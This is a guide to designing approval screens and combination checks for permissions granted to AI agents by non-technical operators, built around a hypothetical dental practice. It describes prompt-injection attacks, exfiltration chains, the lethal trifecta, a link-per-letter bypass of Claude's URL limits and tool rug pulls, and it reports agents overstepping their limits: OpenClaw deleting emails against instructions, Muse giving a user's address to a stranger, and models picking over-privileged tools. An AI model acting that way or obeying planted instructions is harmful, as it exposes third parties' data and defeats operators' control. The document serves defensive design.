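# Asking non-technical operators to approve new capabilities for AI agents: approval screens, dangerous combinations and monitoring

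## What it means to grant an AI agent a new capability

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can look up a booking, move a file or send a message. Offices and households use agents as assistants, and an assistant that starts with one job tends to soon need access to more, such as the calendar, a shared folder or a payment card. A capability is anything the agent can read, change, send, spend or run, and the operator has to approve or refuse each new one. The operator runs the agent and is responsible for it day to day, and in a small business is usually not a programmer.

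In a hypothetical dental practice, the manager has an assistant that reads the inbox and patient calendar. It now requests permission to send email, and in a few months it will request permission to issue refunds.

| Status | Capability | Use at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Has now | Reads the inbox | Sorts messages and spots cancellations |
| Has now | Reads the calendar and patients' contact details | Finds free slots and the patients waiting for one |
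| Asks for now | Sends email to any address | Confirms and moves appointments |
| Will ask for later | Issues refunds | Returns deposits for cancelled visits |

The manager understands dentistry, staffing and patients. She doesn't know how the assistant works, and she shouldn't need to know much about it. But a few facts about how agents act affect what she agrees to when she approves a new capability.

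### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how this usually works. A tool is one operation that a program can perform on request, such as sending an email, and it has a name, a description and a set of blanks to fill in. The surrounding software fetches the list of available tools and passes it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the blanks, which for an email would be the recipient, subject and message. The software calls the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then picks its next step, and one task can take many rounds.

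After the model chooses a call, the software can always stop and ask a person before making it. One weakness is that the model chooses its next step partly based on whatever text the last step returned.

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service such as Gmail, and usually brings several tools at once. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for building connectors. Its makers compare it to a USB-C port because one kind of plug fits many devices. They recommend that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the software show the filled-in blanks before making it. They don't prescribe a particular screen, so whether the manager sees a question at all, and how good it is, depends on the company that built her assistant.

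### Grants, runtime approvals and standing rules

Before any tool can reach the practice's email, the email company has to give the assistant access. The common method is OAuth, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes as a way for an outside application to obtain limited access to a service with the account owner's approval. If the practice uses Gmail, the assistant's software opens a Google page in the manager's browser that lists the requested access, and the manager clicks to allow it. Google then issues a token, an electronic pass that the software presents with every later request, so the manager never has to give the software her password.

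Each item on that page is a scope, a unit of access that an outside service grants. Google describes one of its Gmail scopes as "Send email on your behalf". None of the Gmail scopes Google lists limits who may receive the email, so the table has "any address".

The manager's click on Google's page is a grant, a decision that gives the agent a capability it can use for more than one action. A runtime approval is a yes or no to a single action the agent is about to take, such as sending a particular patient an email with specific wording. A standing rule is an instruction set in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole kind of action.

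People easily confuse these, partly because one product can use all of them within a few minutes. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* covers linking Gmail to the company's assistant, Claude. Google's screen mentions permission to send, so the grant covers sending from the start. By default, Claude still asks before it sends, replies to or forwards anything. In Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. The ordinary settings are standing rules too. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that read-only tools start as "Always allow", while tools that write or delete start as "Needs approval".

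ChatGPT has similar levels of permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The card that asks about a single action may also have a button that approves it and allows future low-risk actions through the same account. A manager who presses that button to approve one action may not realize that she has also set a standing rule.

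OpenAI notes that changing a permission setting doesn't revoke access the operator has already granted at the other company, and that stopping future access requires disconnecting the account. If the dental manager changes sending from "allow" to "ask", the assistant still has access to the mailbox, and only its own software, by stopping to ask her, prevents it from sending an email she didn't want.

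### Who takes part, and who doesn't

Several parties shape what the manager approves, although she sees only one assistant. The agent provider is the company that supplies the assistant and designs its approval questions. The tool maker writes the connector, including the tool names and descriptions that the model relies on and that an approval screen may show the manager. The tool maker may be the provider, the email company or someone the manager has never heard of. The Model Context Protocol requires the assistant's software to treat a tool maker's notes on how a tool behaves as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. A connector's list of tools can also change, so the tools in use by autumn may differ from those the manager looked at in spring.

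The inbox and the calendar are also full of patients' names, phone numbers and complaints. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call people in the patients' position data subjects, meaning people whom the data describes but who neither own the account nor take part in the approval. Their paper, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. They point out that OAuth has no standard way to record that a scope opens up information about a third person, or on whose authority an agent may read it. When the manager allows access, Google receives the account owner's agreement, but the patients are not notified and may find out only if they receive an odd email.

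In practice the manager decides for the patients as well as for herself. A request that describes only the effect on "your account" leaves out most of the people a mistake would hurt.

### Planted instructions and overreach

Much of what a dental practice receives by email is untrusted content, meaning text or images that strangers could have written. An agent that reads it is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in untrusted content and the agent follows them as if the operator had given them. NDTV reported a harmless case in which Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile telling any language model to include a recipe for flan in its message. He then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a full recipe for flan.

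Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the trick works because the operator's request and the stranger's text reach the model in one sequence, and the model can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. If the assistant reads email, an attacker can send it instructions by email without breaking into anything. Providers can lower the odds of success by instructing the model to ignore such messages, but the same model may respond differently on another day, and there are endless ways to phrase the attack. Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody knew how to prevent it with complete reliability. Anthropic's caution about its own automated check suggests that operators still shouldn't count on software to catch every bad action. How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent can do, because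 some sets of capabilities, called dangerous combinations, allow a harm that no single capability allows.

An agent can overreach, or go beyond what the operator asked for, even when no attacker is involved. Chen and colleagues imagine Diana, who asks an agent on her computer to clean up her downloads folder and free some disk space. To be helpful, the agent may also try to clear system-wide caches, which would free space but which she never mentioned. In their other example, Charlie lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers for a literature review, and the database service suspects an attack or bulk copying and locks Charlie out of his account. He had allowed the agent to use the database but had set no limit on how fast or how much it could download.

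For example, a dental practice manager might ask the assistant to fill a cancelled slot on Thursday, with perhaps four waiting patients in mind, and the assistant might write to everyone in the contact list. The assistant could also simply make a mistake. When Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* warned that a model's mistake could have severe consequences if nobody reviewed the message first. A manager who thinks only about hackers will misjudge the permission request, because the assistant can also send the wrong email to the wrong person while trying to help.

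### Why a fixed list of scopes fits badly

OAuth's designers had in mind a person at a screen who approves an application's fixed list of scopes before any work begins. Chen and colleagues argue that agents don't fit this pattern, because the permissions a task requires may emerge only while the agent is doing it.

In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather, then looks for a suitable park. It finds one on Tuesday afternoon, and only then needs permission to book a park and add an event to her calendar. Alice gets a prompt that lists those two scopes but doesn't mention Monday's conversation. She may wonder why an app wants to book a park, or suspect a scam. She would like to know which park and at what price, but the screen offers only "grant" and "deny". If she denies the request, the task fails, but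 granting it, they write, "feels like signing a blank check".

Asking for everything on Monday wouldn't help much, because it wasn't yet clear what the assistant would need. A developer who wants to avoid the Tuesday prompt therefore has to request broad, long-lasting access. Chen and colleagues warn about this temptation, since broad access increases the damage if an agent goes wrong. Also, once an action falls within an existing grant, nothing in OAuth triggers a new question, so an agent can do something irreversible with valid authority without anyone having approved that particular act. At the dental practice, one click on "Send email on your behalf" would cover a reminder to one patient today and a message to all of them next year.

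The draft is a working document, not a standard, written by five people from China Mobile, Huawei and CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry. They didn't test any screens on anyone, so the draft can't show how often real operators misread a late request. Alice, Diana and Charlie are fictional, like the dental practice. The mismatch can be established without a test, because an OAuth request lists scopes but has no standard place for the reason behind them.

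Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a "step-up" procedure in which an agent starts with few scopes. When a service refuses an action, it lists the missing scopes, and the agent's software asks the operator for them. The operator therefore gets the request closer to when the agent needs the access, but still isn't told what the task was. The new request also includes the scopes the agent asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose them. As a result, access tends to accumulate unless someone removes it. Authorization of any kind is also optional in MCP.

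*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, would put conditions into the grant itself. For instance, an agent may add an item to a shopping cart if the amount is 50 or less. The dental manager could use a similar condition to let the assistant write only to patients who already have an appointment, but Google's list of Gmail scopes has no such option. The draft's conditions are also written in a programming language for policies, so somebody would still have to turn them into a sentence that the manager can read and trust.

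### What an approval has to achieve

Better underlying systems would help, but the manager has to decide on a request now. After reading it, she should be able to predict what else the assistant could do if she approved it. "Send email on your behalf" is too vague if she pictures appointment reminders but the scope allows any message to anyone. Designers can improve on this by replacing engineers' names for scopes with consequence categories, which are plain-language groups of actions that have the same effect.

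She also has to be able to refuse without losing too much. If "no" switches off the inbox sorting that the front desk relies on, she will say yes regardless of what the screen shows. Products can avoid this by separating the actions she needs from the ones she may want to refuse. In the settings that Anthropic offers to organizations, an administrator can set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and so can let Claude search and summarize email but block it from sending any. Frequent requests also make refusal less likely through habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a prompt when they see it often.

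The manager also has to be able to find out later what the assistant did. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record. The first shows who approved the grant, when, under which version of the policy, and which scopes it covered. They want this record to outlast the grant. The second covers a single action and ties a person's consent to the details of that action, such as a named park at a stated price. Suppose a patient complains in June about an email from March. The record of the grant would show that the manager had allowed the assistant to send email, but not whether she had seen that message.

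## Finding out what a capability really allows

Before drafting an approval screen, the designer has to find out what the assistant could do once the dental practice's manager agrees, because she has neither the time nor the training to find out herself. The company that supplies the assistant could copy Google's phrase "Send email on your behalf", which is accurate, but knowing what the approval allows would help the designer write something more useful to her.

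### Recording the most each tool could do

The designer first fetches the full list of tools from the connector, since a product page may mention only the popular ones. The designer then writes the most each tool could do next to its name, which can be far more than its maker intended. The practice wants to send appointment reminders, but the model can fill in any recipient and any message, so the entry should read "sends any text to any address".

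Each tool then needs labels. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, derived three kinds from a collection of real MCP tools:

- **Action type** is what the tool does, such as read, create, change, delete, send, spend, or run a program. One tool can have several.
- **Data sensitivity** records whether the tool handles health, financial, location or identity data, or personal messages.
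- **Externality** records whether the effect stays within the operator's own accounts or reaches other people, money or the physical world.

Keeping the action separate from the data helps with a tool that looks up bank records, which only reads but exposes financial information.

Yan's labels don't record whether an effect can be undone, so the designer should add that. Tools that look similar can differ in whether their effects are reversible. According to Nylas, which makes email software for developers, a message moved to the trash in Gmail can be recovered for 30 days, but the permanent-delete operation skips the trash, so the message can't be recovered.

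For the practice, the finished record might look like this:

| Tool | Most it could do | Action | Data | Affects outsiders? | Can the practice undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Read every message | Read | Health, personal messages | No | Nothing to undo |
| Read calendar and contacts | Read every appointment and phone number | Read | Health, contact details | No | Nothing to undo |
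| Send email | Send any text to any address | Send | Whatever the message contains | Yes | No |
| Issue refunds | Pay out as much as the payment company permits | Spend | Financial | Yes | Only if the patient pays it back |

The labels lead to consequence categories that a layperson can recognize. Yan used four: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, and access private information. A single rule about sending can then cover email, text messages and public posts, whoever made the tools. Yan didn't intend the four to cover everything, and changing a calendar entry fits none of them. A dental practice would want a fifth category for calendar changes, because an assistant that moved thirty appointments by mistake would badly disrupt its morning.

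### How well a model can do the labelling

A person can label four tools in a few minutes, but a provider that supports hundreds of connectors will want a language model to do it. Yan tested how well that works on 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and mostly agreed. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 unseen.

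On the 100 unseen tools, the model matched the people's exact set of action labels 69.0% of the time and the main action 90.0% of the time. It agreed with them on data sensitivity for 77.8% of tools and on externality for 86.9%. Yan also compared the model with simpler methods on all 120 tools. This comparison slightly favors the model because the 120 include the 20 used for refinement.

| Method | Exact set of actions | Main action |
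|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad OAuth-style scopes (read, write, admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The scope-based method usually found the main action but rarely found all the actions, because a level such as "write" groups actions with different effects. A designer who builds an approval screen from scope levels alone will have the same problem.

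Yan then simulated an operator who sets a "never" rule for a category of action. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Suppose the practice manager forbids deletion and her assistant has seven tools that can delete something. At that rate, about one of the seven would remain usable. Yan's software stores and reuses each label, so the mislabelled tool would get through every time, and the manager would have no reason to keep watch because she had chosen "never".

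Sending doubtful cases to a person helps a little. When Yan's software asked the operator about any tool whose label had low model confidence, the share that could pass without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary questions rose from 4% to 7%. The model often gave wrong labels with high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Across ten repeated runs, it also changed its action labels for 5 of 10 difficult tools, but for none of 10 clear ones.

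The error rate may be lower on an ordinary office connector, since Yan picked hard tools and the collection leaned towards databases and developer software. It could be higher if the tool maker is dishonest, because Yan didn't test misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. These errors don't affect Yan's separate experiment with 113 people, which used fixed labels checked in advance. A model can reasonably draft the labels, but a person should check every tool that a "never" rule depends on.

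### Why a tool maker's description is not evidence

The people and the model in Yan's test saw only each tool's name, description and input fields, all written by the tool's maker. Nobody ran the tools or read their code. A 90% match therefore shows how well a model understands the descriptions, which may be wrong about what the tools do.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them. They found a mismatch in 9.93%, though this is an estimate because it relies on the model's judgment. A small share of servers accounted for most of the mismatches. Overclaiming, where a tool does less than described, was especially common, but it seldom causes danger and mostly wastes time.

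Tools that do more than their descriptions say are a bigger problem for an approval screen. In one of Shi and colleagues' illustrations, a weather tool also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. In another, a tool that searches local files also searches cloud storage. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers change code and forget to update the description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases where a tool used an input differently from how its description defined it. The paper attributes these mismatches to developers who write the code first and treat the description as an afterthought.

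Tool makers can also attach optional safety labels, for example that a tool only reads, or that its changes are destructive. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a public registry and found that 58.8% of the tools they offered had no such labels. Under the standard, software should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. But according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, products vary in how strictly they do this, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

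The designer can still use these labels as warnings, since there is little risk in believing a maker who says a tool is destructive. A maker's claim that a tool is harmless needs evidence from another source.

Even a correct description can go out of date. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has consented to it. The designer should keep a copy of the tool list that the operator approved and repeat the check whenever the list changes. A server can also change its behaviour without changing the description, and comparing the lists won't detect that.

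### What an audit for excess access adds

An audit checks whether a tool can do things that its description omits or its job doesn't require. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that scans a server's code and descriptions for signs of risky operations, such as writing files or running commands. The program also runs the server in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and feeds it hostile inputs while a monitor records which files the server opens and which network connections it makes.

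On nine servers that outside developers had built to be vulnerable, scanning the code flagged two, and running the servers flagged all nine. The scanner missed the other seven largely because they were written in JavaScript and it could read only Python. It flagged both Python servers.

The sandbox flagged all nine vulnerable servers, but the test included no safe ones, so it can't show how often the sandbox would raise a false alarm. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, despite having different flaws, which suggests that the monitor may have picked up something they had in common. Still, this kind of audit provides evidence about behaviour that reading descriptions can't. It requires a technician, so it's a job for the provider rather than a dental office.

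A simpler audit compares the access a connector requests with the access its tools need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found excess access in six of them. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when its tools needed 32. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete email, although it was advertised as read-only. Claude's Gmail connector requested nothing extra. Both products have changed since these findings from December 2025, so a designer should repeat the comparison. Unused access still matters because the provider may later add a tool that uses it, and the operator will already have agreed to that access.

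### When a screen may say "cannot"

Operators are especially reassured when they read that the assistant cannot do something, and designers are tempted to write this when they have only told the assistant not to do it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one. Her screenshots showed her ordering it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in Fortune (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

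The size of the real inbox seems to have caused the failure. When an agent's working text grows too long for the model, the surrounding software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Dataconomy reports that the large inbox set off a process that removed Yue's safety instruction. The news accounts all rest on her own posts, but the explanation fits how agents work. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and the agent could delete email the whole time. If it had been given read-only access, the mail service would have blocked every deletion even after the instruction was lost.

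Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though her test had been sensible. The small inbox never triggered the compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the agent would behave in the large one.

Controlled tests also show that an instruction guarantees little. Agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran 544 such scenarios on eight models, telling them to use the least powerful tool that would work and showing them how powerful each tool was. In the best configuration, the share of tasks completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Some of the remaining tasks will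 be ones the model failed to finish, so the figure doesn't mean that half the attempts were dangerous. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an earlier study of the same behaviour, cautions that such simulations don't capture the full complexity of real settings. Instructions are still worth giving, but it would be misleading to present them to an operator as a barrier.

A screen may say that the assistant cannot do something only if an enforced limit stops it, meaning a restriction applied by software outside the model, which the model cannot talk itself out of. Restrictions on deleting email could take several forms:

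| Restriction | What applies it | Does it justify "cannot"? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to delete | The model itself | No |
| Automated review of each action | A second model | No, because it can miss some |
| The connector's delete tool set to "Blocked" | The provider's software | Yes, for that tool, until someone changes the setting |
| A token that doesn't include deletion | Google | Yes, for anything done with that token |

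The last two still leave other routes open. If the assistant can also use a browser where the manager is signed in to Gmail, it can press the delete button there without using the connector. The designer has to either check every route before writing "cannot" or name the route the limit covers.

### Cutting the request down

Once the designer knows what a request allows, the next job is to remove whatever the task doesn't need. Security engineers call this least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which it can apply: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool the agent chose, what goes into the blanks (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data comes back, and how much access one agent passes to another. The practice's email request is too broad mainly because the recipient blank accepts any address.

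MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, trims a request at the level of scopes. It begins with each service's published list of which operations each scope allows. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. In mathematical terms, let *x* be 1 for a scope it selects and 0 for one it doesn't. It then minimizes

Σ cost(scope) × *x*(scope)

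on condition that at least one selected scope allows each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows, so a broad scope is expensive. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation in turn doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the scope hierarchy can authorize 24 of the 37 operations.

MiniScope then asks the operator for any access the agent doesn't already have, and checks every call before passing it on. The agent never holds the real credentials. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the message afterwards. The new plan includes a deletion, so MiniScope has to request more access, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. Asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well. The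 commercial models tested found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%.

MiniScope works with scopes, so it can't restrict anything within a scope. If the manager has allowed the agent to send email, MiniScope won't block an email to the wrong patient.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses narrower permissions, each for an action on a particular piece of data, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted cover all of them. In the paper's demonstration, an agent with permission only to read June could not read July or add an event on June 29. The same permissions applied when the agent used a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.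 This would prevent an agent from using the browser to get around a connector's limit.

AC4A is a research prototype with acknowledged gaps. Somebody has to write and maintain the function that translates calls into permissions, and an error in it can let through calls that should be blocked. Permissions last until someone removes them, so permission to change one appointment also lets the agent delete another on the same day. AC4A also can't yet express a condition such as "only if the amount is under $200", which the practice would want for refunds. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sharma and Grossman tested their system with lay operators.

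Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks in Microsoft's system and 3.2% in Google's, at least two sets of permissions would do the job, and neither was a smaller version of the other. For example, an agent that needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either a permission that covers 10 services and allows changes to data, or a read-only permission that covers 27. Which is safer depends on whether the owner worries more about data being damaged or exposed. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a real office would face this choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. For a lay operator, the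 designer would have to describe them by their effects, since she wouldn't understand the permission names.

### The practice's request as two lists

The assistant needs to read the inbox and send email, and Google offers several ways to allow both. The full-access scope includes permanent deletion, and Google tells developers to request it only if they need that. A narrower scope, `gmail.modify`, allows reading, writing and sending but not permanent deletion. The practice needs even less access than that. It needs one scope for viewing messages, which the assistant already has, and one for sending them. The designer can write two lists based on these two scopes and read-only access to the calendar.

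If the manager approves, the assistant **could**:

- send email from the practice's address to anyone, whether or not they are a patient
- write anything in the message, including a wrong name or time
- send one email or hundreds
- reply to strangers who write to the practice

The practice couldn't take any of these messages back after they arrived.

Through these connections, the assistant **could not**:

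- delete email or move it to the trash
- change the mailbox's settings or filters
- add, move or cancel appointments in the calendar
- issue refunds, because neither the email connection nor the calendar connection includes the refund tool

Google enforces the first three, since the token doesn't include the necessary access. The designer should confirm this by trying each action from a test account. If the provider had taken the easier course and requested `gmail.modify`, moving email to the trash would belong in the first list, and only permanent deletion would stay in the second.

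Some reassuring statements don't belong on the second list. The assistant may have instructions to write only to patients, but no Gmail scope enforces that. The provider would need its own software to check each recipient against the patient list. "Cannot send without asking you" is true only until someone changes the approval setting.

The manager might want the assistant only to write drafts, which she would send herself. Google's scope for managing drafts also allows sending, so the provider would have to enforce that limit itself by giving the assistant a tool for writing drafts but not one for sending them.

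## Checking a new capability against what the agent already has

The two lists cover the email connection by itself, but the practice's assistant would use it alongside its existing capabilities. The assistant already reads messages from strangers and can look up every patient's phone number. If it can also send email, a stranger could trick it into sending those numbers out. The designer has to check each request against what the assistant can already do, because the manager is unlikely to spot the problem in a request that mentions only email.

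### How harmless tools combine

In an example of "capability chaining" from *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker gets an agent to read a file with one tool and email the contents with another, although neither tool is malicious. For *Trivial Trojans* (2025), researchers built a malicious weather server by modifying the examples in Anthropic's documentation, then used it to steal financial data from a legitimate banking server connected to the same agent. Few operators would expect a weather server to put a connected bank account at risk, even those who might hesitate before connecting the account itself.

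Checking connectors one at a time misses many of these combinations. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for tools that can read text from outsiders, read private data or send text out. It found 370 servers with at least one such tool, but only 2 that covered all three abilities. Many agents connect to several servers, though, and can get the three abilities from different ones. The count of 2 is also probably low, because the researchers included only tools that worked in their own setup, which cut 5,666 suspect tools to 1,062. An ordinary email connector can do all three, and the sample included 54 servers for email and other communication.

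The researchers then built ten chains of three tools each and planted instructions in content that the first tool would read. With human approval switched off, nine of the ten chains leaked private data in at least one of ten attempts. The most successful chain, which read a web page, opened a local file and sent its contents through Gmail, worked in eight of ten attempts. The chain that never leaked data ended in a tool for naming music collections, which the model had no natural reason to use.

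Results also depended heavily on the model. In 75 attempts on each, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data 53 times, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. All three models are from 2025.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison named the best-known dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

An attacker could send the practice an email that looks like a routine note from an insurer but includes an instruction to reply with the names and phone numbers of this week's patients. The assistant might open the email while sorting the inbox and mistake the instruction for part of its job. It would then look up the calendar and send the reply, using only capabilities that the manager has approved. The theft would fail if the assistant couldn't read strangers' email, had no patient data or couldn't send anything out.

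Designers can easily overlook a way of sending information out. Willison notes that an agent can leak data just by loading an image or offering the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen text. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) describes two cases that looked safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, but those emails could include images stored on an attacker's website, and opening such an email leaked data. Claude's chat product could open only certain web addresses, which stopped attackers from making it open a new address containing stolen data. Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had Claude spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

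A designer should label a tool as able to send data out if it can contact any address that an outsider controls, even if the tool is meant for reading.

Willison thinks sending data out is the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts it by limiting ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. ChatGPT can still read planted instructions, which can make its answers wrong.

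Newer models are much harder to trick. In July 2026, a testing company hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts to plant instructions in the work of three Claude models that were using automated review, and none succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of the review could stop an attack in which a project's setup instructions have the agent run a malicious program.

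An October 2025 paper that Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) gives some reason for caution. Researchers attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed. They adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios, and a determined attacker can keep inventing new ones. A combination check is useful even if attacks rarely succeed, because it limits what a successful one can do.

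### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader, and draws on both the trifecta and a similar rule for programmers who work on Google's Chromium browser. Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
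- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. A session is a stretch of work during which the model keeps the same text in view.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant much like the one at the dental practice. It reads new email from anyone, searches the user's old email and sends replies. A spam message tells it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta suggests three ways to prevent this, each of which removes one property. They would suit the practice to different degrees:

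| Property removed | Meta's method for Email-Bot | Effect at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Process email only from trustworthy senders | The assistant would ignore new patients |
| B | Keep the bot away from sensitive data and systems | It couldn't see who was waiting for a slot |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It could still confirm and move appointments |

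Removing C disrupts the practice least. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it should work only with a person supervising it or with some other reliable check in place.

Willison liked the rule because "change state" covers harms other than data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

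Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule easier to misapply. The practice's payment account is a sensitive system, so a refund tool has both B and C. Adding it to an assistant that reads strangers' email breaks the rule, even if the assistant can't see any patient records. A designer who took B to mean only private data would count two properties and approve the tool. It is more dependable to list untrusted content plus a damaging action as a separate dangerous combination.

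### When nobody is attacking

Meta warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. The trifecta doesn't either, because it describes an attack. In September 2026, Meta's consumer agent, Muse, gave a user's home address to a stranger with no attacker involved.

The user was Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who was testing Muse by having it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer and sent the buyer Robb's address, and the buyer arrived late at night. Muse also messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb didn't know about any of this until afterwards.

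After Muse shared Robb's address, he went through the logs with Meta. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report, says they found that Muse had asked whether it could message buyers once or permanently, and that Robb had chosen "Allow Always". Muse's reply template contained the pickup address, which he had entered himself. Before the logs were checked, TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* had reported that Muse shared the address without permission, while Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* had cautioned that Robb's screenshots didn't show why it had done so.

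Robb had still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Meta said it found no breach of the privacy settings in its review, and Robb said the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

Storing a pickup address and letting Muse answer buyers were each reasonable choices for Robb, but together they let Muse tell a stranger where he lived. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) had said that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but "Allow Always" removed that step for messages to buyers. By the time Meta published *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse needed approval for every purchase, but users could still give lasting permission for other tasks.

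Muse also made an outright error on another of Robb's listings, suggesting he would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error. A combination check can't prevent such errors, but it can show how much harm they could do given the agent's capabilities.

### Comparing before and after

A simple alarm for the trifecta or the Rule of Two would go off for almost every useful email assistant, because reading and answering email already involves all three ingredients. If the alarm sounded again with every later request, the manager would learn to ignore it. She needs to know what this particular request changes, which software can work out in five steps:

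1. **Label each capability.** The labels already record what a tool does, what data it handles, whether it affects outsiders and whether anyone can undo the effect. Add whether outsiders can write what it reads, and whether it can send information out.
2. **Pool the labels** of all capabilities that share a session, a memory or files.
3. **Look for dangerous combinations** in the pool as it stands before the grant.
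4. **Add the new capability** and look again.
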